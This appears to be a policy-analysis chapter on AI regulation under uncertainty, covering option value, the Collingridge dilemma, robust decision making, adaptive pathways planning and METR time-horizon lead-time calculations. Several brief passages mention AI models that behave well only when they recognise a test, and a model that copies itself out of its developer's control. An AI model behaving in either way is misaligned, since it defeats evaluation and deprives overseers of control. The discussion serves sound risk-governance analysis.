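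In 1997 the economists Alistair and David Ulph published a simple model of global warming. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information justified smaller, not larger, emission cuts in the present. Gollier and colleagues suggest that irreversibility may have little effect in such models because the inability to remove greenhouse gases matters only if society might later want to remove more than it can. They thought this unlikely, and expected that if society emitted too much now, it would more likely have to make deeper cuts later.

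Some decisions about AI can't be fully reversed. A developer that publishes a model and later learns that it can help people build biological weapons can't recall every copy. Similarly, lawmakers who manage to repeal a strict, entrenched regulation can't recover the projects abandoned or the research time lost because of it.

The case for waiting depends partly on how fast people learn and how fast the risk grows. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action gains an advantage when learning is slow and the climate may soon reach a tipping point. By the same reasoning, governments have more reason to wait on AI risks that grow gradually and cause repairable damage, such as ordinary fraud, than on risks that could become catastrophic before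 anyone has measured them well.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Society also tends to face a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it (Edge, *The Collingridge Dilemma*). Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, society can change its direction fairly easily but knows little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses may depend on the technology too heavily to change it without great cost.

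The dilemma weakens the case for simply waiting, because the value of an option can shrink while its holder gathers information. A hospital that has used an AI system for a month can easily return to its old procedures, but after ten years it may have no staff who remember them. Collingridge named entrenchment, competition, lead times and scale as causes of this inflexibility.

He thought society should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into preserving the ability to control it later. He advised preferring decisions that are reversible, flexible and "corrigible", meaning easy to correct. For example, the hospital could keep training some staff to work without the AI system, and a legislature could write a regulation so that it is easy to amend.

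*Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering knowledge and control separately, because a risk may be well understood but hard to control, or the reverse. It finds that risk management has tended to be harder when technological capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined", which describes general-purpose AI. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* connects Collingridge's work with current concerns about accountability and public engagement. Those concerns apply here because a decision that preserves options for a company may remove them for the public, as when a firm keeps the freedom to publish a model's weights.

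### An invented example of monitoring

The following two-period example is invented, and its numbers are separate from those in the earlier tables. Severe harm has a probability of 0.3 and costs 100. A strict regime costs 30 and reduces the harm to 20. The government can also pay 2 for monitoring, which reveals the severe state in time with probability q. If it receives a warning, it introduces the strict regime, and for now there are no false alarms. The expected values are:

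- **Waiting:** −0.3 × 100 = −30
- **Acting now:** −30 − 0.3 × 20 = −36
- **Monitoring, then acting on a warning:** −2 − 0.3 × [50q + 100(1 − q)] = −32 + 15q

The 50 in the last calculation is the cost of the strict regime plus the remaining harm. Monitoring beats waiting when 15q is greater than 2, or q is above about 0.13, so it can miss most severe cases and still be worth doing. If monitoring never gives a warning in time, though, the government has wasted 2.

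The result changes if severe harm has a probability of 0.6. Waiting is then worth −60, acting now −42 and monitoring −62 + 30q. Monitoring still beats waiting unless q is very small, but it beats acting now only if q is above two thirds.

| Policy | Probability of severe harm 0.3 | Probability of severe harm 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −30 | −60 |
| Acting now | −36 | −42 |
| Monitoring, q = 0.2 | −29 | −56 |
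| Monitoring, q = 0.5 | **−24.5** | −47 |
| Monitoring, q = 0.8 | **−20** | **−38** |

Bold figures are better than both waiting and acting now by more than 1.

As with the information package, a rough idea of the probability of severe harm is enough. If q is 0.5, monitoring is the best of the three policies whenever that probability is between 8% and about 51%. But the government also needs a reasonable estimate of q, which may be just as hard to agree on.

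Acting now performs badly at a probability of 0.3 partly because none of its cost can be recovered. Suppose the law expires unless lawmakers renew it, and letting it expire recovers 20 of its cost of 30 if the danger proves unreal. Acting now is then worth −36 + 0.7 × 20 = −22, and monitoring is better only if q is above two thirds. A government can therefore keep its options open by regulating early, if it can undo the regulation.

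### Three conditions for an option to have value

The probability q depends on whether the signal is informative, whether it comes before the lead time runs out, and whether someone is able and willing to act on it. Suppose that monitoring has a 0.8 chance of detecting the danger, a detection has a 0.5 chance of coming in time, and the government has a 0.5 chance of acting on a timely warning. Then q is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and at the original probability of 0.3 monitoring is only slightly better than waiting. If the chance that the government acts falls to 0.3, q falls to 0.12 and monitoring is worse than waiting, even though the monitoring is just as good.

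**The signal must be more likely when the danger is real than when it is not.** Suppose monitoring also produces false alarms in a fraction f of benign cases, each leading to an unnecessary strict regime costing 30. The expected value of monitoring becomes −32 + 15q − 21f. With q at 0.5, monitoring beats waiting only if f is below about 0.26. If warnings are equally common in both states, monitoring is always worse than waiting. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test reduces q, while a test that exaggerates what a novice could do with the model increases f.

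**A warning must come early enough to leave time to respond.** A government can look for earlier warnings, but it can also shorten the time it needs to respond by drafting legislation, training inspectors and agreeing on emergency powers in advance. This preparation can be as valuable as better monitoring. Plans that set triggers for action have to allow for the response time.

**Someone must be able and willing to act.** *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how firms adopt AI, cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every sequence of decisions is a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses in the meantime, and a meaningful choice when the time comes. For a government, the right may be a legal power, which a US state would lose if federal law pre-empted its AI rules. A limit on losses is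 harder to guarantee if the harm could be catastrophic. The later choice is meaningful only if evidence could change the government's decision.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A firm that waits stays flexible but doesn't learn to use the technology, while a firm that runs a pilot learns things about itself that will help it decide later. Monitoring can also prepare a government for later decisions, since it may gain contacts inside AI companies and staff who know how to test AI systems.

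### When "keeping options open" means delay

"Keeping options open" can also be an excuse for doing nothing. *Precautionary principle*, by Gollier and Treich, notes that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence. A company that opposes regulation, for example, can always say that better evidence is coming. The precautionary principle was partly a response to this problem. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Gollier and colleagues quote, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and Treich add that people can also misuse this principle for demagogy or protectionism.

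The reception of the Ulphs' work shows how easily a technical result can become an argument for delay. Times Higher Education reported that, according to their findings, cutting carbon dioxide emissions would be economically damaging and increasing them might even be beneficial. Alistair Ulph also told the magazine that cuts would raise fuel prices, with dangerous political effects. That concern may have been reasonable, but it was about the cost of cutting emissions, not the value of learning more.

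Waiting for uncertainty to disappear may also mean waiting indefinitely. Pindyck saw little evidence that people were resolving their uncertainty about the social costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction, and assessments of these costs kept changing. The same may be true of AI, because researchers face questions about each new generation of models that they did not resolve by testing the previous one.

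Waiting has option value only if the government monitors the evidence and acts on it. In the example, a government that waits and ignores the evidence is left with −30, or −60 if severe harm is more likely. Someone who wants to delay regulation to keep options open should be able to say what evidence they expect, when they expect it and what they would do if the news were bad.

This does not fully answer the objection, because interested parties can also distort the estimate of q. A company can claim that tests will settle the question sooner than is likely, and a campaigner for immediate restrictions can claim that they will take longer. There is no long record of warnings about AI catastrophes to check either claim against. A government can make its own estimate easier to check by announcing which findings would lead it to act and when it expects to have them. If that date passes without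 an answer, its estimate of q was probably too high, and it should lower the estimate before it decides to wait again.

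## Robust decision making: testing policies against many futures

The examples so far have used a few evidence states and a few disputed numbers. Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing policies against hundreds or thousands of combinations of such numbers. Analysts simulate each policy under each combination, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to handle them. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1990s, and planners have used it mainly for water supply and climate policy.

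In robust decision making (RDM), analysts start with a proposed policy and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. People who disagree about how likely the failure is can still investigate that question together, whereas the usual approach is to try to agree on probabilities before ranking policies. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) presents RDM as a way to manage uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove it.

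### Framing the problem and running the futures

Analysts and stakeholders first sort the problem into four parts, called XLRM. The monitoring example from the previous section is small enough to show how this works.

| Part | Meaning | In the monitoring example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties that the decision-maker doesn't control | The probability of severe harm (p) and the chance that monitoring leads to timely action (q) |
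| L | Levers, or the available policies | Waiting, acting now, or monitoring and acting on a warning |
| R | Relationships that connect policies and uncertainties to results | The formulas for each policy's expected value |
| M | Measures of success | How far a policy falls short of the best of the three |

The relationships are usually a computer model, but here they are three formulas. Waiting is worth −100p, acting now is worth −30 − 20p, and monitoring, if there are no false alarms, is worth −2 − p[50q + 100(1 − q)].

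In the second step, analysts test every policy against many futures, each of which is one complete set of assumptions. If p and q can each take the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, there are 81 futures. If a policy fails when its regret is more than 10, waiting fails in 45 futures, acting now in 26 and monitoring in 21.

RDM analysts often prefer the policy that performs acceptably in the largest number of futures. Unlike minimax regret, this criterion doesn't let one extreme future determine the choice. But the count depends on which futures the analysts include. If they had only tested values of p up to 0.5, monitoring would never have failed. So the fact that monitoring failed in 21 of the 81 futures doesn't mean it has a 26% chance of failing.

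### Scenario discovery

In the third step, scenario discovery, analysts look for the conditions that the failures share. With two uncertainties, they could find these conditions by looking at a grid, but real studies may have dozens of uncertainties.

A common tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a "box" containing all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, for example the futures with the lowest values of p. Each time, it picks the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. It can later add slices back. The method is called "patient" because it makes small cuts, so that one poor early cut does not spoil the result.

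The analyst then chooses among the boxes that the algorithm has produced. Density is the share of futures in a box that are failures, and coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. Smaller boxes tend to have higher density and lower coverage. For the 21 failures of monitoring, some possible boxes are:

| Box | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 81 | 21 | 26% | 100% |
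| p at least 0.6, q at most 0.7 | 28 | 21 | 75% | 100% |
| p at least 0.6, q at most 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 86% |
| p at least 0.7, q at most 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 71% |

The third box is a reasonable compromise. It gives the rule that monitoring fails when severe harm is more likely than not and a warning has at most an even chance of leading to timely action. Officials can discuss that rule without studying all 81 results. A good box also uses few variables, since a rule with nine conditions would be hard to explain or remember.

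### Comparing and revising the policies

In the fourth step, the analysts compare trade-offs. Acting now and monitoring fail in similar numbers of futures but never in the same ones. Acting now fails mostly where severe harm is unlikely. A government that chooses monitoring over acting now is therefore betting that severe harm is not both likely and hard to catch in time. RDM doesn't produce a single ranking, so the government has to make that judgement itself.

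The fifth step is to revise the policy. Monitoring fails where q is low, so the government could prepare its response in advance. Suppose this preparation adds 1 to the cost of monitoring and raises q by 0.3, up to a maximum of 1. Compared with the same three policies, monitoring with preparation fails in 9 futures instead of 21. In all 9, p is at least 0.7 and q was at most 0.4 before preparation.

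The analysts would then repeat the process with the revised policy and with futures they had left out, such as ones with many false alarms. They might also find that they had framed the problem badly and need to go back to the first step.

### The Inland Empire water plan

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a full-scale application of the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency took slightly more than half of its water from a local groundwater basin, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater by 2025 and to increase recycling more than sixfold. The agency was confident that this plan would work under past climate conditions, but it had not yet considered climate change.

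RAND's researchers adapted an existing computer model that tracks the flow of water through a region. Climate scientists combined the results of 21 global climate models, which suggested that by 2030 winter rainfall might rise by roughly 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The scientists used this range to generate hundreds of possible weather sequences, which the researchers combined with different assumptions about groundwater, urban development, imports, costs and delays in building the agency's projects. Planners helped to design the model and discussed its results at workshops. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops so that later projects could refine the approach.

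The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the researchers concentrated on 200 futures in which rainfall declined. For each one, they added the cost of supplying water over 35 years to the cost of any shortages and counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion. That limit was within 20% of what the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held. In one future, the total was $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion from shortages.

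The original plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely only when three things happened together:

- rainfall fell sharply;
- climate change greatly reduced the supply of imported water;
- less water seeped naturally into the groundwater basin.

The researchers then tested eight alternatives, for nine plans in all. Four added measures immediately and made no later changes. The other four allowed the agency to add measures later if its reserves, averaged over five years, fell below a set level. The measures included faster recycling, more efficient water use and capturing storm water to refill the basin.

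Allowing the original plan to change in this way reduced failures from about 120 to 30, without any extra measures at the start. Taking all the measures immediately removed almost all the failures. The agency also expected many local sources to become cheaper than imports, so early action would lower its costs as well as its risk. This made the most ambitious plan look close to no-regret, although RAND noted that it could use a lot of staff time and political goodwill, which were not included in the model.

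All 200 futures were dry, so they could not show whether the ambitious plan was no-regret in a wetter climate. The wider project found a wet scenario in which recycling went well and even the original plan produced more water than the region needed, at unnecessary expense. An AI study that included only dangerous futures would have the same bias and make strict policies look better than they are.

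According to RAND, the agency used the results to explain its plan to partner organisations and to argue for more ambitious measures. Planners seem to have found the analysis useful, but RAND was describing its own work, and the results are all simulated. Researchers have done too few laboratory and field evaluations of RDM to establish how much it improves decisions.

### The Colorado River and shared measures

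The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states later used RDM on a larger problem, the future of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Their 2012 study covered 23,508 futures. One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a major reservoir, above 1,000 feet. The lower basin became vulnerable when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.

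The participants built one portfolio of measures that emphasised reliable supply and another that emphasised the environment. A third portfolio included every measure in either of them, and a fourth included only the measures that the first two shared. The fourth portfolio helped identify low-regret steps, because people with different priorities had chosen the same measures.

AI policymakers could do something similar without a computer model. People who fear catastrophe and people who fear overregulation could each write a package of measures, then see which measures appear in both. But the shared measures may not be enough. In the Colorado study, the portfolio with the most measures had the greatest potential to prevent shortages, and the two camps in AI policy might agree only on measures that are too weak if the risk is severe.

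### Attempts to apply the method to AI

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full method to an AI policy question. Researchers have written AI scenarios, run strategy games and published many probability forecasts. RDM also requires testing several policies in a large set of futures, searching for the conditions in which each fails, and using the results to improve them.

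RAND itself has sometimes used only part of the method. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a project that set out how the water district could monitor the investments it had already planned, without formally developing alternative strategies to compare. A partial study like this can be worth doing, but it can't show that one policy is more robust than another.

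*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct use of RDM's ideas for advanced AI. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, publish policies on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and restrict risky releases. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies and governments should do together if prevention fails. One neglected case is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself further, which leaves everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

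Mengesha cites RDM as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts, but does not build a model or simulate any policies. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. The authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Reviewers would look for gaps and overlaps in the plans and suggest improvements. Companies with good plans might receive benefits such as access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

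Such a registry would cover part of the first two steps of RDM, because participants would have to describe their options and consider how they would respond in each scenario. But it would include perhaps a few dozen scenarios, too few for a systematic search. Mengesha acknowledges that the authority could choose the wrong scenarios, that participants could file plans they don't intend to follow, and that a full registry could create false confidence. A simple version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a government could find out fairly cheaply whether it can learn anything useful from the filed plans.

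*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the computational side of the method. It recommends agent-based models, in which simulated companies, governments and citizens follow their own rules and affect one another. Modellers would fill in the four XLRM parts and have a computer search tens of thousands of scenarios for policies that hold up well. The series outlines two models, one about fairness between demographic groups and one about existential risk. It calls these outlines rough and preliminary and reports no simulation results or policy findings.

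### Exploring without predicting

The main objection to using RDM for AI is that nobody has a validated model of how AI policies affect outcomes. The Inland Empire water model was uncertain in many ways, but its designers could rely on conservation of mass and decades of weather records. No comparable data or scientific laws connect a licensing rule to the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a simulation's results might look rigorous but only reflect the modelers' guesses.

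RAND's researchers had a similar argument about military models in 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands. During the roughly two months a British fleet took to reach the islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the battle. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight could come from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

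RDM's developers answer that a model can be useful for exploring even if it can't predict. An exploratory model shows what follows from many different assumptions, without treating any of them as correct. In 1982, the British needed to know which forces to bring, rather than exactly how the battle would go. A simulation could have helped them choose by showing which plans depended on fragile assumptions.

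Lempert illustrates this reply with a study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The researchers used an agent-based model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. Projected mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten, so the model was of little use as a forecast. Even so, a tax alone and a tax combined with subsidies consistently did better than subsidies alone or no action. The combination did better than the tax alone unless climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The researchers then had a computer search for plausible futures that contradicted this conclusion, and it found none.

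This example shows that a model can help people choose between policies without making accurate predictions. But the researchers only used futures that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and in which new technologies spread no faster than any had in the past. Modellers have no such history of AI catastrophes to help them rule out implausible futures. If they allow very wide ranges of inputs, every policy may fail in some futures and succeed in others, and the choice will again depend on which futures people take seriously.

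A model of doubtful accuracy is more useful for finding a policy's weaknesses than for proving the policy safe. Suppose a simulation shows an incident-reporting law failing because developers stop recording near misses. Officials can investigate whether that might happen without trusting the rest of the model. But if the law succeeds in 10,000 simulated futures, that may be because the modellers left the same danger out of all of them. Using several models built on different theories reduces this problem, and Lempert lists this "model pluralism" among the central features of planning under deep uncertainty.

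Modellers could begin with narrower questions about processes that people understand better. For example, they could simulate how many staff an agency needs to keep a backlog of incident reports from delaying serious warnings. They would vary the number of reports, the share that are trivial and the time available to respond. The results could show the conditions under which a reporting system would stop working, though they would not estimate the risk of catastrophe.

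Building a model can also be too expensive for many organisations. A cheaper alternative is assumption-based planning, a RAND method that RDM draws on and that the US Army used to revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions a plan needs to succeed, then consider which might prove false during the plan's lifetime. The information package, for instance, depends on developers reporting honestly, officials recognising a serious warning and someone having the power to act on it. If honest reporting looks doubtful, the government can add penalties for concealment to encourage it, and independent inspections to limit the damage if developers conceal problems anyway.

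## Adaptive pathways: agreeing in advance when to change course

Planners use robust decision making to find the conditions in which a policy would fail. In adaptive pathways planning, they also decide in advance what to do if those conditions approach. The Inland Empire study included a simple version, in which the water agency could add measures whenever its reserves fell below a set level. A full pathways plan covers a longer sequence of measures, and planners estimate when each one will stop being enough and how early they must start on its replacement.

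Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues built the method from two earlier ones in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Warren Walker and colleagues introduced the first, adaptive policymaking (also known as dynamic adaptive planning), in 2001. Planners who use it write a basic plan, list the ways it could fail and prepare a response to each. The second, adaptation pathways, shows which measures can follow one another and how long each would last.

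### Drawing the map

Planners begin with a measurable objective. Haasnoot and colleagues use the example of the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to large parts of the Netherlands. The objective there is to have no floods and no more than about one water shortage every ten years for the next century, without harming nature. The planners then assess what would happen under current policy in several scenarios. If the outcome in any scenario falls short of the objective, they need new measures.

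For each possible measure, they then estimate the adaptation tipping point, at which the measure no longer meets the objective. A dike built for half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point when the sea has risen by half a metre. The date when this happens, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the "sell-by date", depends on how fast the sea rises. A rough estimate of the date is enough, such as 50 years from now, but possibly 40 or 60.

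The date when a measure fails also depends on the objective. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that the existing water policy would last about 30 years. Newer model results suggested about 50 years, because the original pathways would have met a much stricter target of one shortage in 100 years. A vague objective therefore makes it impossible to say when a measure has failed, and policymakers sometimes prefer vague objectives.

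The planners can now draw their options like a metro map. Each line is a measure, a terminal station marks its tipping point, and transfer stations show where they can switch to another measure. In one illustration, the current policy fails after four years and there are four possible replacements. Measures A and D would work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Measure B would fail after about five more years, forcing another switch. Measure C would last the century in every scenario but one. A scorecard next to the map gives the costs and side effects of each complete route, so planners can see whether a cheap first step leads to an expensive second one.

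People with different values will prefer different routes. In the IJsselmeer example, supporters of strong government control would manage the lake's level, environmentalists would reduce demand for water, and people who trust markets would rely on new technology. But all of them could accept more efficient water use as a first step, and they don't need to settle their disagreement until their preferred routes diverge.

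Planners next choose signposts, the indicators they will watch, and triggers, the values at which a pre-agreed action starts. They also take steps now to protect later choices. For example, the Dutch government might not need to raise the lake's level before 2080, but it could restrict building around the shore to keep that option open. Planners then carry out the immediate measures, monitor the signposts and leave the other measures until a signpost reaches its trigger.

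A trigger has to come well before the tipping point because a replacement takes time to prepare. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call the last safe moment to choose a replacement a decision node:

Latest decision date = date of the tipping point − lead time

If a flood barrier will be inadequate in 2070 and a new one takes 30 years to plan and build, the government must decide by 2040.

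The 2013 example was a heavily simplified illustration. Its dates came from expert judgement and earlier studies, because no available model of the delta was fast enough to simulate all the routes. Planners can therefore use the method without a detailed model, but their dates will be less reliable.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known pathways plan protects London and the land along the Thames estuary from tidal flooding. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published the plan with partners in 2012. About 1.4 million people live behind the defences, which include the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in east London.

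According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a report on the first ten years of monitoring, the original plan had four main deadlines. The agency and its partners would raise the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier by 2040 and those upstream by 2065. By 2070 they would upgrade or replace the barrier and raise the downstream defences again, and by 2100 they would raise the upstream defences again. The agency proposes to change only the dates, not the heights. It can bring a deadline forward if the sea rises faster than expected, or push it back if the sea rises more slowly.

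The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, and how many people and properties are at risk. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. For the first full review, the agency adopted the highest scenario in the official UK projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and planned to test its decisions against a range of other scenarios.

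The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results of that review. The deadline for raising the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050. The agency still expects to need a new or upgraded barrier by 2070, but it must now choose one by 2040 instead of 2050. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building another at Long Reach. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now closer, so the agency kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier at a third site. It will reassess them by 2030.

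Longer lead times also contributed to these changes. The Environment Agency extended the time between choosing a barrier and needing it from 20 years to 30, to allow for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Those defences are still due by 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, roughly 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are wearing out faster than expected.

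The agency changed the plan's deadlines in response to evidence before the defences became inadequate, so the plan has passed a modest test. No government has yet had to make the hardest decision, which is whether to commit to an expensive new barrier decades before London needs it.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has a similar plan for the whole country, called the Delta Programme. It covers both flooding and fresh water, so it involves many more decisions and authorities than the Thames plan, and its dates are only loosely tied to particular scenarios. In *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016), the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL advised the programme to create a group to look for relevant signals in the outside world. The programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy.

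The Thames planners attach dates to the heights their defences must reach. The Signal Group at first looked for any clear trend instead of setting a threshold for each indicator. Its early work produced a warning that sea-level rise might accelerate, and the programme responded with more research but did not speed up construction. This can be a sensible response to a weak signal, since research costs less than building a dike. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Officials might start preparing when a trend would appear by chance up to 25% of the time, but require less than 5% before making a large investment.

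The Dutch planners also distinguish signposts that track the cause of a problem from those that track its effects. Global sea level usually gives an earlier and clearer signal than flood damage, because damage also depends on the weather and on where people build. But damage is more likely to persuade politicians. Similarly, AI models' test results can give earlier warning than reports of actual harm, which are more convincing but may come too late.

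### How pathways plans fail

**Random variation can hide a real change or look like one.** The Thames Barrier becomes hard to maintain if it closes more than 50 times a year on average. It closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but in most years since 1982 it has closed five times or fewer, and by 2021 the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase. A trigger based on a single year would have produced a false alarm. An average over several decades would avoid this but might reveal a real increase too late.

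The Dutch planners tested this trade-off with simulated weather. In a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, half the simulations showed a statistically clear trend in drought between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow gave a signal about ten years later. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends such tests before a government adopts a plan. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* adds that a set of signposts should be relevant, observable and complete, but no larger than necessary.

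**An early measure can close off later ones.** If the Dutch decided to keep the IJsselmeer at its present level and install large pumps to drain it, they would rule out raising the lake to store extra fresh water. Each decision might seem reasonable by itself. The map shows planners which routes a measure would close off, but only among the routes they have thought of.

**A trigger may occur without anyone acting.** The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the Thames's fixed flood defences, or 39% by length. In much of London, an 1879 law allows it to carry out work that an owner has neglected and recover the cost. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to force owners to maintain their defences, so even if it monitors them just as well, it is less able to respond.

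*Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017), a study of the Delta Programme, concludes that technical and political signposts require different people and different ways of learning. Engineers can measure sea level, but they can't decide how much flooding the public should tolerate. Similarly, in an AI plan, researchers can test what a model can do, but a wider group should decide how much risk to accept. If that group has not agreed on the trigger beforehand, it may not start arguing about acceptable risk until the trigger occurs.

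### The lead-time test for AI

A pathways plan works only if:

Time to detect + time to decide + time to implement < time from trigger to danger

The Thames plan can meet this condition because the sea rises slowly, but AI capabilities change much faster. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 5 millimetres during an 18-month delay.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the task's difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

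METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original data. A forum summary, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, puts the revised doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. METR published another update in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

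If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times during an 18-month delay, growing by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. The 18 months are an assumption, since there is no established figure for how long a government takes to respond to a warning about AI. A government might spend 3 months detecting the problem, 9 deciding what to do and 6 putting the decision into effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert a month, or about 160 working hours. The trigger must then be set at 160 hours divided by the factor by which the length of tasks models can complete grows during the delay.

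| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Implement | Total delay | Growth in horizon | Latest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 18 months | 23 times | 7 hours |
| Authority to act agreed in advance | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months | 10 months | 5.7 times | 28 hours |
| Authority agreed and measures already built | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months | 2.4 times | 67 hours |

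An unprepared government would have to start preparing when models could do only a day's work, or about 7 hours. In METR's January 2026 data, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. At a doubling time of four months, the best models would pass 7 hours less than two months later. In this example, a government that still needed 18 months to prepare as of late 2026 would be too late.

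A better-prepared government can wait for a higher trigger, but it may have trouble measuring when that trigger has been reached. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update extends the range, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's uncertainty range was 2.3 times its best estimate. At four months per doubling, that is almost five months of progress, as long as the best-prepared government's entire delay.

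Sea level rises gradually, but AI capabilities can jump with a single release, so a new model can pass a trigger that no earlier model came near. METR's main series also covers only public models, and not all of those. The Hugging Face attack began during an exercise inside OpenAI, so a trigger that depends on public releases could miss a danger that arises earlier in development.

### How much depends on the doubling time

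The result is sensitive to the growth rate, and the evidence on that rate is mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate covers one company and does not translate directly into a doubling time for task horizons, but a cautious planner should at least consider what would happen if that doubling time fell to two months.

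| Doubling time | Growth during an 18-month delay | Growth during a 5-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 months | 512 times | 5.7 times |

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends exaggerate what AI can do. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. When models designed new AI evaluations in its November tests, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

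This is good evidence against reading a time horizon as a measure of general ability. It is less reassuring about dangers that come from well-defined technical tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, because these resemble the tasks on which models improve fastest. A government could therefore use different triggers for different risks, based on tests close to the harm in question. It would need to measure the growth rate for each risk, since a doubling time for software tasks is little guide to, for example, the risk from biological weapons.

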